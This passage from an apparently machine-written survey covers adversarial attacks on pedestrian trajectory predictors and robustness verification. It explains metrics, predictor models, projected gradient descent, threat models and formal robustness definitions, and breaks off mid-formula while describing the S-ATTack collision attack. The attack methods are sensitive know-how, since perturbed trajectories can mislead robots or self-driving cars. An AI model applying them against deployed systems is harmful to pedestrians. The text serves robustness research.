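# Adversarial attacks on pedestrian trajectory prediction models and the verification of their robustness

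## What a pedestrian trajectory predictor does and what an attack on one is

A pedestrian trajectory predictor is a program that forecasts where people will walk over the next few seconds from where they have walked over the last few. Delivery robots and self-driving cars need these forecasts to plan paths that leave people room, and designers of stations and public squares use them to simulate crowds. Nearly all predictors are now neural networks, and a small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can cause a large error in its output. An adversarial attack on a predictor is a search for such a change. Verification tries to show that no change below a given size can cause a large error.

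### The task and the data

In the standard setting, a pedestrian trajectory predictor receives a person's last 8 positions on the ground, taken 0.4 seconds apart, and forecasts the next 12, which cover 4.8 seconds. Each position is a pair of coordinates. The predictor also receives the past positions of everyone else in the scene, called neighbours, because people steer around each other. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TRAJPAC*, write the predictor as a function g(X₀, X₁, …, X_N), where X₀ is the past of the person whose path is being forecast and X₁ to X_N are the pasts of N neighbours. One past is 16 numbers, so the input for a scene with five people is 80 numbers. A single forecast is 24 numbers.

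On a robot, these positions come from a detector, which finds the people in each camera image or laser scan, and a tracker, which links the detections over time into one path per person. The predictor takes these paths as input. For the research datasets, annotators produced the paths in advance.

The two main datasets are ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD). ETH/UCY consists of 54.5 minutes of video from elevated cameras in five outdoor scenes (ETH, HOTEL, UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2), with about 15 people in an average frame and 75 in the fullest, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins et al., 2025). Its positions are in metres. Researchers train on four scenes and test on the fifth, then rotate, so the model is always tested on a new scene. SDD holds five hours of overhead video from a university campus, with positions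 in pixels. A pixel covers a different distance in different videos, so SDD errors are hard to interpret as real distances. According to *Social Graph Mamba* (2026), SDD also contains cyclists, skateboarders and cars. Some robustness studies use Trajnet++, a benchmark that combines ETH, UCY and another recording, with one fixed split and 9 past positions instead of the usual 8.

These datasets are small, and the positions they record are inexact. *Encore* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of improving on current scores to annotation noise in the ETH and HOTEL scenes.

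### How researchers measure error

Suppose a pedestrian walks straight ahead at 1.25 metres per second. The ground truth, the path the person took, is (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0), (1.5, 0) for the next three time steps, in metres. Forecast A drifts to the left: (0.5, 0.1), (1.0, 0.2), (1.5, 0.6). It misses by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these distances, 0.3 metres, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the last of them, 0.6 metres. Forecast B has the pedestrian stop at (0.3, 0) and stay there. It misses by 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 metres, which gives an ADE of 0.7 metres and an FDE of 1.2 metres.

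Most current predictors offer several forecasts, because the same past can lead to different futures: someone approaching a corner may turn or walk on. This is multimodal prediction. To avoid punishing a model for covering both possibilities, researchers draw 20 forecasts and count only the one closest to the ground truth:

best-of-20 ADE = min over k = 1…20 of (1/12) Σₜ ‖ŷₖ,ₜ − yₜ‖₂

Here ŷₖ,ₜ is the position at step t in forecast k, and yₜ is the true position. If A and B were a model's only two forecasts, its best-of-2 ADE would be 0.3 metres, and B would not count. Researchers usually take the minimum for FDE separately, so the best ADE and FDE can come from different forecasts.

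Best-of-20 scoring uses the ground truth to pick the best forecast, but a robot does not have the ground truth when it has to act. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) acknowledges that the measure favours multimodal predictors. Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026) report in *DD-MDN* that the great majority of predictors attach no probability to their forecasts, and that models built for accuracy tend to be overconfident. The score can also understate the effect of an attack, which could send 19 of the 20 forecasts into a wall, leave the twentieth alone, and hardly change the score.

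Neural networks lead by less when only their most likely forecast is counted. For pedestrians in the Argoverse 2 driving dataset, *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.79 metres for the rule "keep walking at the same velocity" and 0.56 metres for its own network.

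### The predictors

The oldest model that still appears in robustness studies is the Social Force model of 1995, which does not use a neural network. It treats each pedestrian as a particle attracted to a goal and repelled by other people and obstacles, and it predicts the pedestrian's path by adding up these forces.

Social-LSTM (2016) replaced these hand-written rules with learned ones. It processes each person's path with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, and a pooling layer merges the summaries of people who are close together. Several later models differ mainly in how they merge this information. Social-GAN (2018) keeps the largest value of each feature across neighbours and adds random noise to generate many possible futures. Directional pooling, or D-Pool, uses relative positions and velocities. Social-Attention learns how much weight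 to give each neighbour, and Social-STGCNN treats the scene as a graph with people as its nodes. PECNet (2020) predicts the end point first, then the path to it.

Four models from 2020 to 2022 carry most of the verification work:

- Trajectron++ (2020) is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns a distribution over futures given the past and then samples from it.
- AgentFormer (2021) is a Transformer whose attention mechanism covers all people and all time steps together.
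- MemoNet (2022) stores past paths from its training data along with where they led, and bases its forecast on stored cases that resemble the new one.
- MID (2022) is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise spread over the walkable area and removes the noise in many small steps until a path remains. This is slow: in tests by Zhang and colleagues, 10,000 runs of MID took about 20 hours on a desktop computer.

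EqMotion (2023) is designed so that rotating or shifting the whole scene rotates or shifts its forecast in the same way. AutoBot uses attention blocks to learn the joint distribution of everyone's paths.

Accuracy has since improved. Hetzel and colleagues saw a plateau on ETH/UCY since 2023, and the gains up to mid-2026 were indeed small. *MoFlow* (2025) introduced a predictor that needs only one generation step. *Intention-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) introduced IAD, which combines predicted end points with short-term direction and speed. *AGMA* (2026) improved the distribution from which a model draws its futures. The largest gain came in November 2026, when *SpecFlow* (Xu, Han and Zhou, 2026) reported an average best-of-20 ADE of 0.15 metres, against 0.19 for the next best model in its comparison. SpecFlow generates a person's future accelerations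 and derives the positions from them.

| Predictor | Year | ETH/UCY, ADE/FDE in metres | SDD, ADE/FDE in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-GAN | 2018 | 0.61 / 1.21 | 27.23 / 41.44 |
| MID | 2022 | 0.21 / 0.38 | 7.61 / 14.30 |
| MoFlow | 2025 | 0.20 / 0.32 | 7.50 / 11.96 |
| IAD | 2025 | 0.19 / 0.31 | 6.85 / 11.22 |
| DD-MDN | 2026 | 0.19 / 0.31 | 7.19 / 11.82 |
| AGMA | 2026 | 0.18 / 0.29 | 7.23 / 10.92 |
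| Encore | 2026 | 0.17 / 0.28 | 6.11 / 9.84 |
| INTraJ (Chen and colleagues) | 2026 | 0.17 / 0.26 | 6.19 / 9.87 |
| SpecFlow | 2026 | 0.15 / 0.22 | 7.38 / 11.57 |

All scores are best-of-20. The scores for Social-GAN, MID and MoFlow come from the tables of Xu and colleagues, and the others come from the models' own designers. Small differences between rows mean little, because reported scores for the same model can vary. Trajectron++ averages 0.20/0.39 metres in the comparison by Chen and colleagues but 0.37/0.65 metres in *AGMA* on the same dataset. Research groups also use different test sets for SDD. *Encore* uses a random split of 60 clips, while other groups use the split from an older benchmark.

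Nobody appears to have published an attack on any of the predictors from 2025 and 2026 in this table, or a proof of robustness for one. Their designers use "robustness" to describe results from tests that don't search for the worst possible input. Hetzel and colleagues shortened the observed past to two positions, and the average ADE of DD-MDN rose only from 0.19 to 0.20 metres. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the neighbours' future paths that their model predicts internally, and found that its error grew gradually. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, June 2026) still tested Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MemoNet and MID, the newest of which dates from 2022.

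### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial attacks began with image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "stop sign" to a picture. For a classifier f and an image X, an adversarial example is the image plus a small perturbation R that changes the label. The smallest such perturbation solves

minimise ‖R‖₂ subject to f(X + R) ≠ f(X)

To a person the two pictures look the same, so the correct label has not changed and the new one is a mistake.

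A predictor can be attacked in the same way, by changing a recorded path instead of an image. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, give an example in which Social-LSTM forecasts sensible paths for everyone in a scene, but forecasts a collision once one person's recorded past is changed by less than 5 centimetres. Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe a pedestrian who is about to cross a street. Because the recorded path has been altered, the car forecasts that the person will stay on the pavement, and it keeps its speed. A forecast has no label for an attack to change, so the attacker has to define carefully what counts as a failure.

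Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an L∞ radius of 3 centimetres lets every coordinate of every recorded position move by up to 3 centimetres at once. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 16 coordinates of one person's recorded past move by 3 centimetres, the L2 norm is 0.03 × √16 = 0.12 metres. An L2 radius of 0.12 metres would also allow a single coordinate to move by 12 centimetres if the rest stayed put. The gap between the two norms grows with the number of coordinates. For five people, moving each of the 80 coordinates by 3 centimetres gives an L2 norm of 0.27 metres. Comparing a radius in one norm with a radius in the other therefore requires knowing how many people were in the scene.

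### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find a harmful perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first picks a quantity to increase or decrease, such as the distance between the forecast and the ground truth or the gap between two people's forecast paths. The search then runs as follows.

1. Start with a perturbation R of zero, or a random one inside the perturbation radius.
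2. Add R to the recorded past and run the predictor.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each input coordinate the direction and rate at which a small change to it would move the chosen number.
4. Move R a small step along the gradient, or against it if the aim is to make the number smaller.
5. If R has left the allowed region, pull it back to the edge. For L∞ this means clipping each coordinate to the radius, and for L2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation in proportion.
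6. Stop if the forecast has failed. Otherwise return to step 2.

Saadatnejad and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds and 0.2 metres per coordinate, and stopped as soon as two forecast paths collided.

A simple predictor shows why centimetres can matter. It assumes that a person keeps the velocity of the last step. If x₀ is the last recorded sideways position and x₋₁ the one before, the forecast for the twelfth step is x₀ + 12(x₀ − x₋₁), or 13x₀ − 12x₋₁. The gradient is +13 for the last position, −12 for the one before and zero for the six older ones. With an L∞ radius of 3 centimetres, PGD pushes x₀ to +0.03 and x₋₁ to −0.03 and stays there, because step 5 of the algorithm undoes any further move. This shifts the end of the forecast by 25 × 0.03 = 0.75 metres, and the average shift over the twelve steps is 0.42 metres. An attack with an L2 radius of 3 centimetres can shift the end by at most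 0.53 metres.

If the rule took the velocity from the first and last of the eight positions instead, the same 3 centimetres would move the end of the forecast by about 13 centimetres, but the rule would respond slowly to a real turn. Sensitivity to the latest positions is partly a consequence of responding quickly, and it need not mean that a model has learned something wrong. SpecFlow also computes its future positions from the last observed position and velocity. It is an open question whether its learned accelerations cancel an error in those two values.

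A neural network's gradient changes with its input, so PGD needs many rounds and can get stuck at a perturbation that is harmful but not the worst possible. A successful PGD attack proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful one doesn't rule out failures, which is why researchers work on verification.

### What the attacker has access to

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires the network and all its weights, which researchers call white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The most restricted form is decision-based access, where the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded. *DTP-Attack* (2026) describes a decision-based attack on predictors of vehicle motion. The attack moves along the boundary between perturbations that work and those that fail, while keeping the path close to the original. On two driving datasets,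 it made the predictors mistake the vehicle's manoeuvre in 41 to 81 percent of cases, with changes below 0.45 metres. Those figures are for vehicles, and a shift of 0.45 metres is much larger relative to a walking step than to a car's movement.

An attacker can also compute a perturbation on their own model and hope that it transfers to the target. Saadatnejad and colleagues found that perturbations made for one pedestrian predictor could cause others to fail. *STEP* (2025) tested four predictors on driving data, found similar transfer, and concludes that an attacker would not need access to the target model. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weak defence, and it is reasonable to test robustness with white-box attacks even where no real attacker would have the weights.

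### How the recorded past could change

In nearly all experiments, researchers edit the numbers in a dataset. Outside the laboratory, an attacker would have to cause the change and could do so in a few ways.

An attacker could mislead the predictor by walking differently, in which case the recorded positions would be correct. The attacker would control only their own path, and it would have to be one a person can physically walk. Limiting how far an attack can shift each position does not guarantee this. If two successive positions are shifted 20 centimetres in opposite directions, the implied speed between them changes by one metre per second. Yet virtually all attacks limit only the displacement of the past positions, according to *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), a study of predictors for self-driving cars.

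An attacker could instead interfere with the sensors, or exploit the detector and tracker, so that the system records people where they were not. This could affect several people at once, and the recorded path need not be one a person could walk. Such an attack is harder to aim because the attacker manipulates light or laser returns, while the predictor receives only the resulting coordinates. Physical attacks of this kind exist, mostly against vehicle systems.

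The most direct attack alters the data between tracker and predictor. It gives the attacker control over every coordinate and comes closest to what the experiments assume. It is also the least convincing threat, because an intruder who can rewrite the predictor's input inside a car can probably rewrite its forecast or the steering command with less effort. The threat makes more sense where the positions arrive from outside, for example when cameras on a building guide a robot.

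Tracking errors can disturb a predictor's input without an attacker. Saadatnejad and colleagues chose their radius of 0.2 metres because good localisation methods misplaced people by more than that on average in each frame. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) treats attacks and tracking errors as the same kind of disturbance. A model that withstands every perturbation within a radius also withstands accidental errors within it, but a model that withstands accidental errors may still fail under attack. In the constant-velocity example, random errors spread evenly between −3 and +3 centimetres shift the end of the forecast with a standard deviation of about 0.3 metres, while the worst case shifts it by 0.75 metres.

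## How forecasts differ from class labels, and what robustness then means

Many attacks on trajectory predictors copy a method from image classification, which limits the size of the change to the input, follows the gradient, and checks whether the output has become wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues object that the last step has no exact meaning for a forecast. Unlike a class label, which is either right or wrong, a forecast is nearly always off by some distance, even without an attack. It is also less clear for a recorded path than for a picture what counts as a "small" change and what the right answer would be after it.

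### A distance instead of a label

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, for example from "stop sign" to "speed limit", and nobody has to decide how large the mistake is. A forecast is a list of coordinates, and almost any change to the pedestrian's past positions moves them a little. A researcher therefore has to choose a measure D of the distance between two paths, usually the average displacement error (ADE), and a safety constant s, the distance beyond which a changed forecast counts as a failure.

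Published values of the threshold s differ widely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use 1 metre when they compare a forecast with the ground truth and 0.5 metres when they compare it with the model's own unperturbed forecast. Zhang, Jin and colleagues use 2 metres in their main tests on ETH/UCY and up to 5 metres in others. If a pedestrian keeps walking at 1.25 metres per second, a forecast that they stand still is off by 3.25 metres on average over the 12 steps. That forecast counts as a failure at s = 2 metres but as safe at s = 4 metres, so two studies that both report a robust model can mean very different things by it.

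The ADE also treats all directions alike. Shifting a forecast by 0.8 metres along the direction of walking makes the predicted arrival about 0.6 seconds early or late, but the same shift sideways can move the predicted position from the pavement into the road. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* lists attacks on vehicle predictors with other objectives, such as pushing a forecast only sideways or only lengthwise, pulling it towards a path the attacker chooses, or making it cross the self-driving car's path.

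For pedestrians, Saadatnejad and colleagues chose collision as the failure. Their attack succeeds when the forecast for one person comes within 0.2 metres of a neighbour's forecast at the same time step. This criterion needs no ground truth and relies instead on the fact that people rarely bump into each other. It still requires a threshold. Unattacked predictors also forecast some collisions, so only the increase in the collision rate counts as evidence.

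Object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in an image and label them, fall between classifiers and forecasters. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) measure the overlap of two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. They accept a box if its overlap with the true box stays above a threshold under the worst perturbation. Detection therefore needs a distance and a threshold, as forecasting does. But a detector can also fail outright when a box disappears or its label changes, which has no counterpart in forecasting.

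### Several right answers, and no upper limit

A picture of a stop sign has one correct label, while a multimodal predictor has to cover several possible futures. The predictor also draws its forecasts at random, so it produces a different set each time it runs on the same input. A difference between forecasts made before and after an attack may therefore come from the sampling alone. To account for this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare each attacked forecast with the whole distribution of unattacked ones.

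Averaging forecasts is also risky when a pedestrian could take several different paths. The mean of a left turn and a right turn is a path straight ahead, which may lead into a wall. Randomized smoothing, a defence from image classification, can have this problem because it runs a model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the outputs.

A second obstacle to smoothing is that forecasts have no natural limits. A class score lies between 0 and 1, and a box lies inside its image, but a forecast position can be anywhere on the ground. If 1 percent of the noisy copies produce a completely wrong class score, the mean score changes by at most 0.01. If 1 percent of the forecasts end 100 metres away, the mean forecast can move by a metre. Because the proofs for averaged outputs rely on a known range, Bahari and colleagues either clamp forecasts to a fixed range or take the median instead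 of the mean, a method that Chiang and colleagues developed for detectors.

### What "small" means for a recorded past

A typical image classifier receives about 150,000 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. An attacker can change all of them slightly without anyone noticing, which is why researchers assume that the correct label stays the same.

Nobody looks at the 16 numbers that make up a pedestrian's recorded past, so the usual justification for a perturbation radius, that the change is imperceptible, does not carry over. Saadatnejad and colleagues write that imperceptibility is not the main interest here, and their radius of 0.2 metres per coordinate reflects localisation errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use 0.03 metres. For vehicles, *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests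 limits between 0.25 and 1 metre. A radius could also be based on what a person can physically do, or on what an anomaly detector would let through. A robustness result for a radius chosen on one of these grounds is little evidence about robustness under the others.

An attack on an image can work by adding up the tiny effects of changes to thousands of pixels. A pedestrian's recorded trajectory has too few coordinates for that, so a change of a few centimetres can have a large effect only if the model responds strongly to individual positions.

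### The constant-velocity predictor, worked through

For the constant-velocity rule, the worst errors at that radius are +3 and −3 centimetres in the last two positions, which move the forecast for step k by 0.03 + 0.06k metres. In the earlier example, the attacker changed only one coordinate. If the attacker changes the other coordinate in the same way, the forecast moves √2 times as far.

| Step | Time ahead | Shift, one coordinate attacked | Shift, both coordinates attacked |
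|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 s | 0.09 m | 0.13 m |
| 4 | 1.6 s | 0.27 m | 0.38 m |
| 8 | 3.2 s | 0.51 m | 0.72 m |
| 12 | 4.8 s | 0.75 m | 1.06 m |
| Average of all 12 | | 0.42 m | 0.59 m |

These shifts are larger than the errors the rule makes without an attack. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, measured an average ADE of 0.39 metres and FDE of 0.83 metres for the rule on ETH/UCY. It beat every single-forecast neural predictor in their comparison, the best of which had an ADE of 0.44 metres. They point out that the rule is sensitive to measurement noise because it does no filtering.

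Learned models also tend to rely on the most recent positions, though to a lesser degree. Schöller and colleagues found that removing the older recorded positions did not make a neural predictor worse. Saadatnejad and colleagues added noise to one observed position at a time, and the forecasts changed most when the noise fell on the last one.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If both positions are off by +3 centimetres, the velocity stays the same and the whole forecast moves by 3 centimetres. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) reports similar behaviour for *Trajectron++* on the driving dataset nuScenes. When all past positions moved together, the forecast moved by about the same amount. When only some of them moved, the ADE reached twice the size of the perturbation and the FDE 2.5 times. Image attacks have no equivalent,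 because pixels have no order in time. The L∞ radius does not distinguish between a harmless common shift and a harmful alternating one.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that deviations under PGD also usually grow over the forecast in learned driving models, and that the resulting paths often stay smooth while leaving the lane or overshooting a turn. Checking only for jerky forecasts would therefore miss many of them.

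### When the recorded future is the wrong yardstick

Suppose a tracker introduced the ±3 centimetres in the example. The person walked straight ahead, so the recorded future is still what happened, and a forecast that ends 0.75 metres to the side is wrong.

Suppose the person really moved that way. Their sideways velocity over the last step was 0.15 metres per second higher, which at a normal walking pace is a turn of about 7 degrees. A forecast that continues this turn ends 0.75 metres to the side and may well be right, but the recorded future comes from a person who did not turn. At a perturbation radius of 0.2 metres, the turn can reach almost 40 degrees, and a predictor that ignored it would be useless on a street.

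The same numbers can thus mean a failure or a correct forecast, depending on what caused them. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023) distinguishes "disruptive" perturbations, such as sensor noise, which make the input less reliable, from "complementing" perturbations, which simulate motion that could really occur. It counts adversarial attacks that construct realistic past trajectories as complementing. The ground truth remains valid for disruptive perturbations but becomes doubtful for complementing ones.

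For cars, the problem can be physical. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* gives the example of a driver who intends to turn left at a crossing but tries to make an oncoming self-driving car forecast otherwise. The attack alters the car's past trajectory until the forecast no longer shows the turn. But after that altered past, the car may no longer be able to turn. The forecast then matches what the car will do, so the self-driving car has not been misled, yet the usual evaluation still records a successful attack. Schumann and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier attack studies in general. The remedy, so far developed for vehicles, is to change the future trajectory along with the past one and keep both within what the car can do.

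That remedy would help less with pedestrians. A walker can stop or turn within a step or two, so nearly every recorded future is still possible after a change of a few centimetres. But a recorded future may have become much less likely, and predictors forecast what is likely. Limits on acceleration can rule out impossible futures, but they don't determine how probable the remaining ones are.

### People react to each other

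Changing one person's recorded past also changes the forecasts for the people nearby. Saadatnejad and colleagues tested what happens when their attack search ignores this and treats the neighbours' forecasts as fixed. The search failed in a scene where their attack had previously succeeded, because the neighbours' forecasts shifted enough to prevent the collision once the model ran on the changed past. An attacker who wants a collision has to account for these shifts. In another scene, changing one pedestrian's past made the forecasts of two others collide.

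The ground truth problem is worse when neighbours react to each other. If the person had really walked differently, the neighbours might have stepped aside, so their recorded futures would be wrong as well. This affects the collision rates in some studies more than others. Saadatnejad and colleagues' rates are less affected because they compare one forecast with another, both made from the changed scene. Bahari and colleagues count how often a forecast comes near the recorded paths of the neighbours, who were reacting to the original scene.

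### Four definitions

*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust model as one that gives consistent outputs when its input changes slightly. Most attack studies instead measured the distance between the attacked forecast and the ground truth. Zhang, Xu and colleagues formally defined both ideas.

Let X̂₀, …, X̂_N be the recorded pasts of the person and the N neighbours, and let Y_f be the ground truth. B(X̂ᵢ, r) is the set of all pasts that differ from X̂ᵢ by at most r in every coordinate. The model g draws its forecasts at random, so its output is a probability distribution over paths, and Y ∈ g(X₀, …, X_N) means that Y is one of the paths the model could produce.

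Label robustness at this scene means:

for all Xᵢ ∈ B(X̂ᵢ, r), i = 0…N, and all Y ∈ g(X₀, …, X_N): D(Y, Y_f) ≤ s

Pure robustness means:

for all Xᵢ ∈ B(X̂ᵢ, r), i = 0…N, and all Y ∈ g(X₀, …, X_N), there is a Ŷ ∈ g(X̂₀, …, X̂_N) with D(Y, Ŷ) ≤ s

Zhang, Jin and colleagues later added two definitions. "Robustness for all possible predictions" is label robustness with the L2 norm in place of L∞. "Robustness for the optimal prediction" looks only at the forecast closest to the ground truth:

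for all Xᵢ ∈ B(X̂ᵢ, r), i = 0…N: min over Y ∈ g(X₀, …, X_N) of D(Y, Y_f) ≤ s

| Definition | Forecasts that have to pass | What they have to be close to | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label robustness | every possible one | the ground truth | L∞ |
| Pure robustness | every possible one | some unperturbed forecast | L∞ |
| All possible predictions | every possible one | the ground truth | L2 |
| Optimal prediction | the one closest to the ground truth | the ground truth | L2 |

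In the two L2 definitions, each person has their own radius r, whereas the proof by Zhang, Jin and colleagues limits the perturbation of the whole scene. When all N+1 people in a scene are perturbed at once, a proof for a scene-wide radius R covers only up to R/√(N+1) per person. With five people, a certified radius of 0.73 metres shrinks to 0.33 metres per person.

### Accuracy and stability

Label robustness depends on a model's accuracy as well as its stability, so a simple predictor can be label-robust without being purely robust. With the settings of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (r = 0.03 metres, s = 1 metre for label robustness and 0.5 metres for pure robustness), the constant-velocity rule is never purely robust, because the attack can move its forecast by an average of 0.59 metres in any scene. But the rule is label-robust wherever its unattacked ADE is below 0.41 metres, and its average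 error is 0.39 metres.

A predictor that always forecasts that people stay where they are is purely robust everywhere, because an attack can move its forecast by only 4 centimetres. But it misses by about 3 metres for anyone walking at a normal pace, so it fails label robustness even without an attack.

For a model that makes a single forecast, the triangle inequality connects label robustness and pure robustness. If the unattacked error is e and the attack cannot move the forecast by more than s, the attacked error is at most e + s. Conversely, a model that is label-robust at s is purely robust at 2s, since both forecasts lie within s of the ground truth. With the thresholds above, a purely robust model whose unattacked error is below 0.5 metres is also label-robust. A failure of label robustness alone therefore usually means that the unattacked forecast was already inaccurate. The diffusion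 model MID, for instance, failed label robustness but passed pure robustness for one person in the ETH scene and another in ZARA1.

Label robustness matters to anyone who wants to know whether a forecast will still be right when the input is noisy. But as Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge, checking it requires the ground truth, which exists only for scenes that have already ended. A robot could in principle check pure robustness while moving.

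### Problems with "every possible forecast"

If a model outputs a normal distribution around a predicted path, it gives some probability to every point in the plane, so every path is a possible forecast. Label robustness then fails for every s, even when the input is unchanged, because some possible forecasts are kilometres from the ground truth. Pure robustness always holds, since every forecast possible after an attack was already possible before it, and the nearest old forecast is therefore at distance zero. An attack could shift nearly all of the probability from the road to the pavement without violating pure robustness.

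Restricting the output to a few discrete paths, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues assume, only partly fixes pure robustness. The definition requires every forecast made after an attack to be near one made before it, but it allows earlier forecasts to disappear. Suppose a model forecasts that a person at the kerb will either cross or stay, and after an attack forecasts only that they will stay. The model still meets the definition, even though it has lost the forecast that should have made a car slow down.

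Applying the requirement to "all possible predictions" also penalises useful variety. If a person might either walk straight on or turn off at a right angle, the two paths are 4.6 metres apart on average over 4.8 seconds. Whichever way the person goes, a model that covers both paths has a forecast that misses the ground truth by 4.6 metres, so it cannot be robust at a smaller s. Zhang, Jin and colleagues concede that models built to give diverse forecasts would need a much larger safety constant. With a constant that large, a forecast that a walking person stands still would also count as safe.

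They introduced the "optimal prediction" for this reason, but it has the same weakness as best-of-20 scoring. If an attack leaves each forecast only a 10 percent chance of landing within s of the ground truth, the chance that at least one of 20 forecasts does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. With 100 forecasts it is almost certain. The model therefore passes in most runs even though 90 percent of its probability is more than s from the ground truth, and drawing more forecasts makes it look more robust. If a model outputs a normal distribution, the minimum distance to the ground truth over all possible forecasts is zero, so the definition always holds.

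The experiments test looser versions of the definitions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the best of 20 forecasts instead of every forecast, so their label robustness is in practice close to robustness for the optimal prediction. They also require robustness to all but a small fraction of perturbations instead of all of them, which lets them draw conclusions from samples. Zhang, Jin and colleagues count a perturbed input as safe if at least 99 percent of its forecasts lie within s. This improves on the formal definition because very unlikely forecasts no longer decide the outcome.

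A better approach may be to compare the two distributions directly. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for forecasts of single quantities such as sales. It calls a model robust if, at every future time step, the Wasserstein distance between the forecast distributions before and after a perturbation stays below a limit. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If half of the probability was on the pedestrian crossing and an attack moves it to a spot 4 metres away, the distance is 2 metres. The distance increases when an attack removes a likely future from the forecast, but unlikely forecasts hardly affect it.

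Their definition also allows for outputs that ought to change. A researcher specifies a transformation of the input and one of the output, and when the input is transformed, the output must change in roughly the specified way. If a whole scene moves 3 centimetres to the left, the forecast should too. If a pedestrian has actually turned by 7 degrees, one could require the forecast to turn as well, but someone would have to specify by how much. Neither *TrajPAC* nor *TrajRS* uses this kind of definition. The definition also compares one time step at a time, so it can miss a change in how positions combine into paths.

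### What carries over from images

Gradient attacks such as PGD work on forecasts with little adaptation, and even a single gradient step can be enough. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* reports that one step raised the ADE about twentyfold and the FDE more than thirtyfold for one driving model at one crossing. Perturbations also transfer between predictors, as they do between classifiers, and Schumann and colleagues note that this transfer is strong when the predictors have learned from similar datasets.

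Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples, also improves robustness but can reduce accuracy. When Saadatnejad and colleagues retrained the D-Pool predictor this way, it forecast fewer collisions under attack, but its ADE rose from 0.57 to 0.60 metres. They compare this to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classifiers. Randomized smoothing also works once researchers adapt it to unbounded outputs and multiple possible futures.

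One can argue from this that the differences are only a matter of degree, since fixing D and s gives every forecast one of two labels, safe or unsafe. *DTP-Attack* relies on this step to attack vehicle predictors. The smoothed model in *TrajRS* outputs 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and its certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), the formula for a two-class classifier. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that are safe, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

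The image method also has a weaker basis than the comparison so far suggests. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) concluded that security was a weak reason to study only small, restricted changes to images. Small changes can also alter an image's correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined a handwritten-digit classifier that was proven, for 87 percent of test images, to keep its correct answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers then made changes within that limit that, according to human judges, turned one digit into another. The classifier kept its old answer, as the proof guaranteed, and agreed with the judges on only 12 percent of the images altered by hand. A pedestrian predictor that withstands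 every 20-centimetre change would make the same mistake when a change of that size comes from a real turn.

The smoothed model in *TrajRS* needs the ground truth as an input to determine whether a forecast is safe, so it can certify only recorded scenes. A smoothed image classifier produces its label and certified radius without the correct label, so it can also certify new pictures.

The other difference is how the correct answer can be updated after the input is altered. Tramèr and colleagues could show people the altered digits and ask what they now saw, but nobody can look at an altered past trajectory and report where that pedestrian would have gone. Each recorded past has one recorded future, so a researcher who changes the past can only model the future that would have followed.

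## Attack experiments on pedestrian data

The first adversarial attack on pedestrian trajectory predictors, S-ATTack ("socially-attended attack"), dates from 2021, and Saadatnejad and colleagues published it in *Transportation Research Part C* in 2022. It changes one person's recorded past positions until the predictor forecasts a collision with a neighbour. The researchers chose collisions partly because designers of predictors had cited collision-free forecasts as evidence that their models had learned social behaviour. S-ATTack appears to remain the most detailed attack study on pedestrian data.

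### How S-ATTack finds a collision

The attacker picks one person in the scene, person 1, and adds a perturbation R to that person's recorded past, leaving the neighbours' pasts unchanged. Saadatnejad and colleagues repeat this with every person as person 1.

The predictor then forecasts a path for everyone. The distance matrix D(R) has one row per neighbour and one column per future step, and its entries are

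dⱼ,ₜ = ‖Ŷⱼ,ₜ − Ŷ₁,ₜ‖

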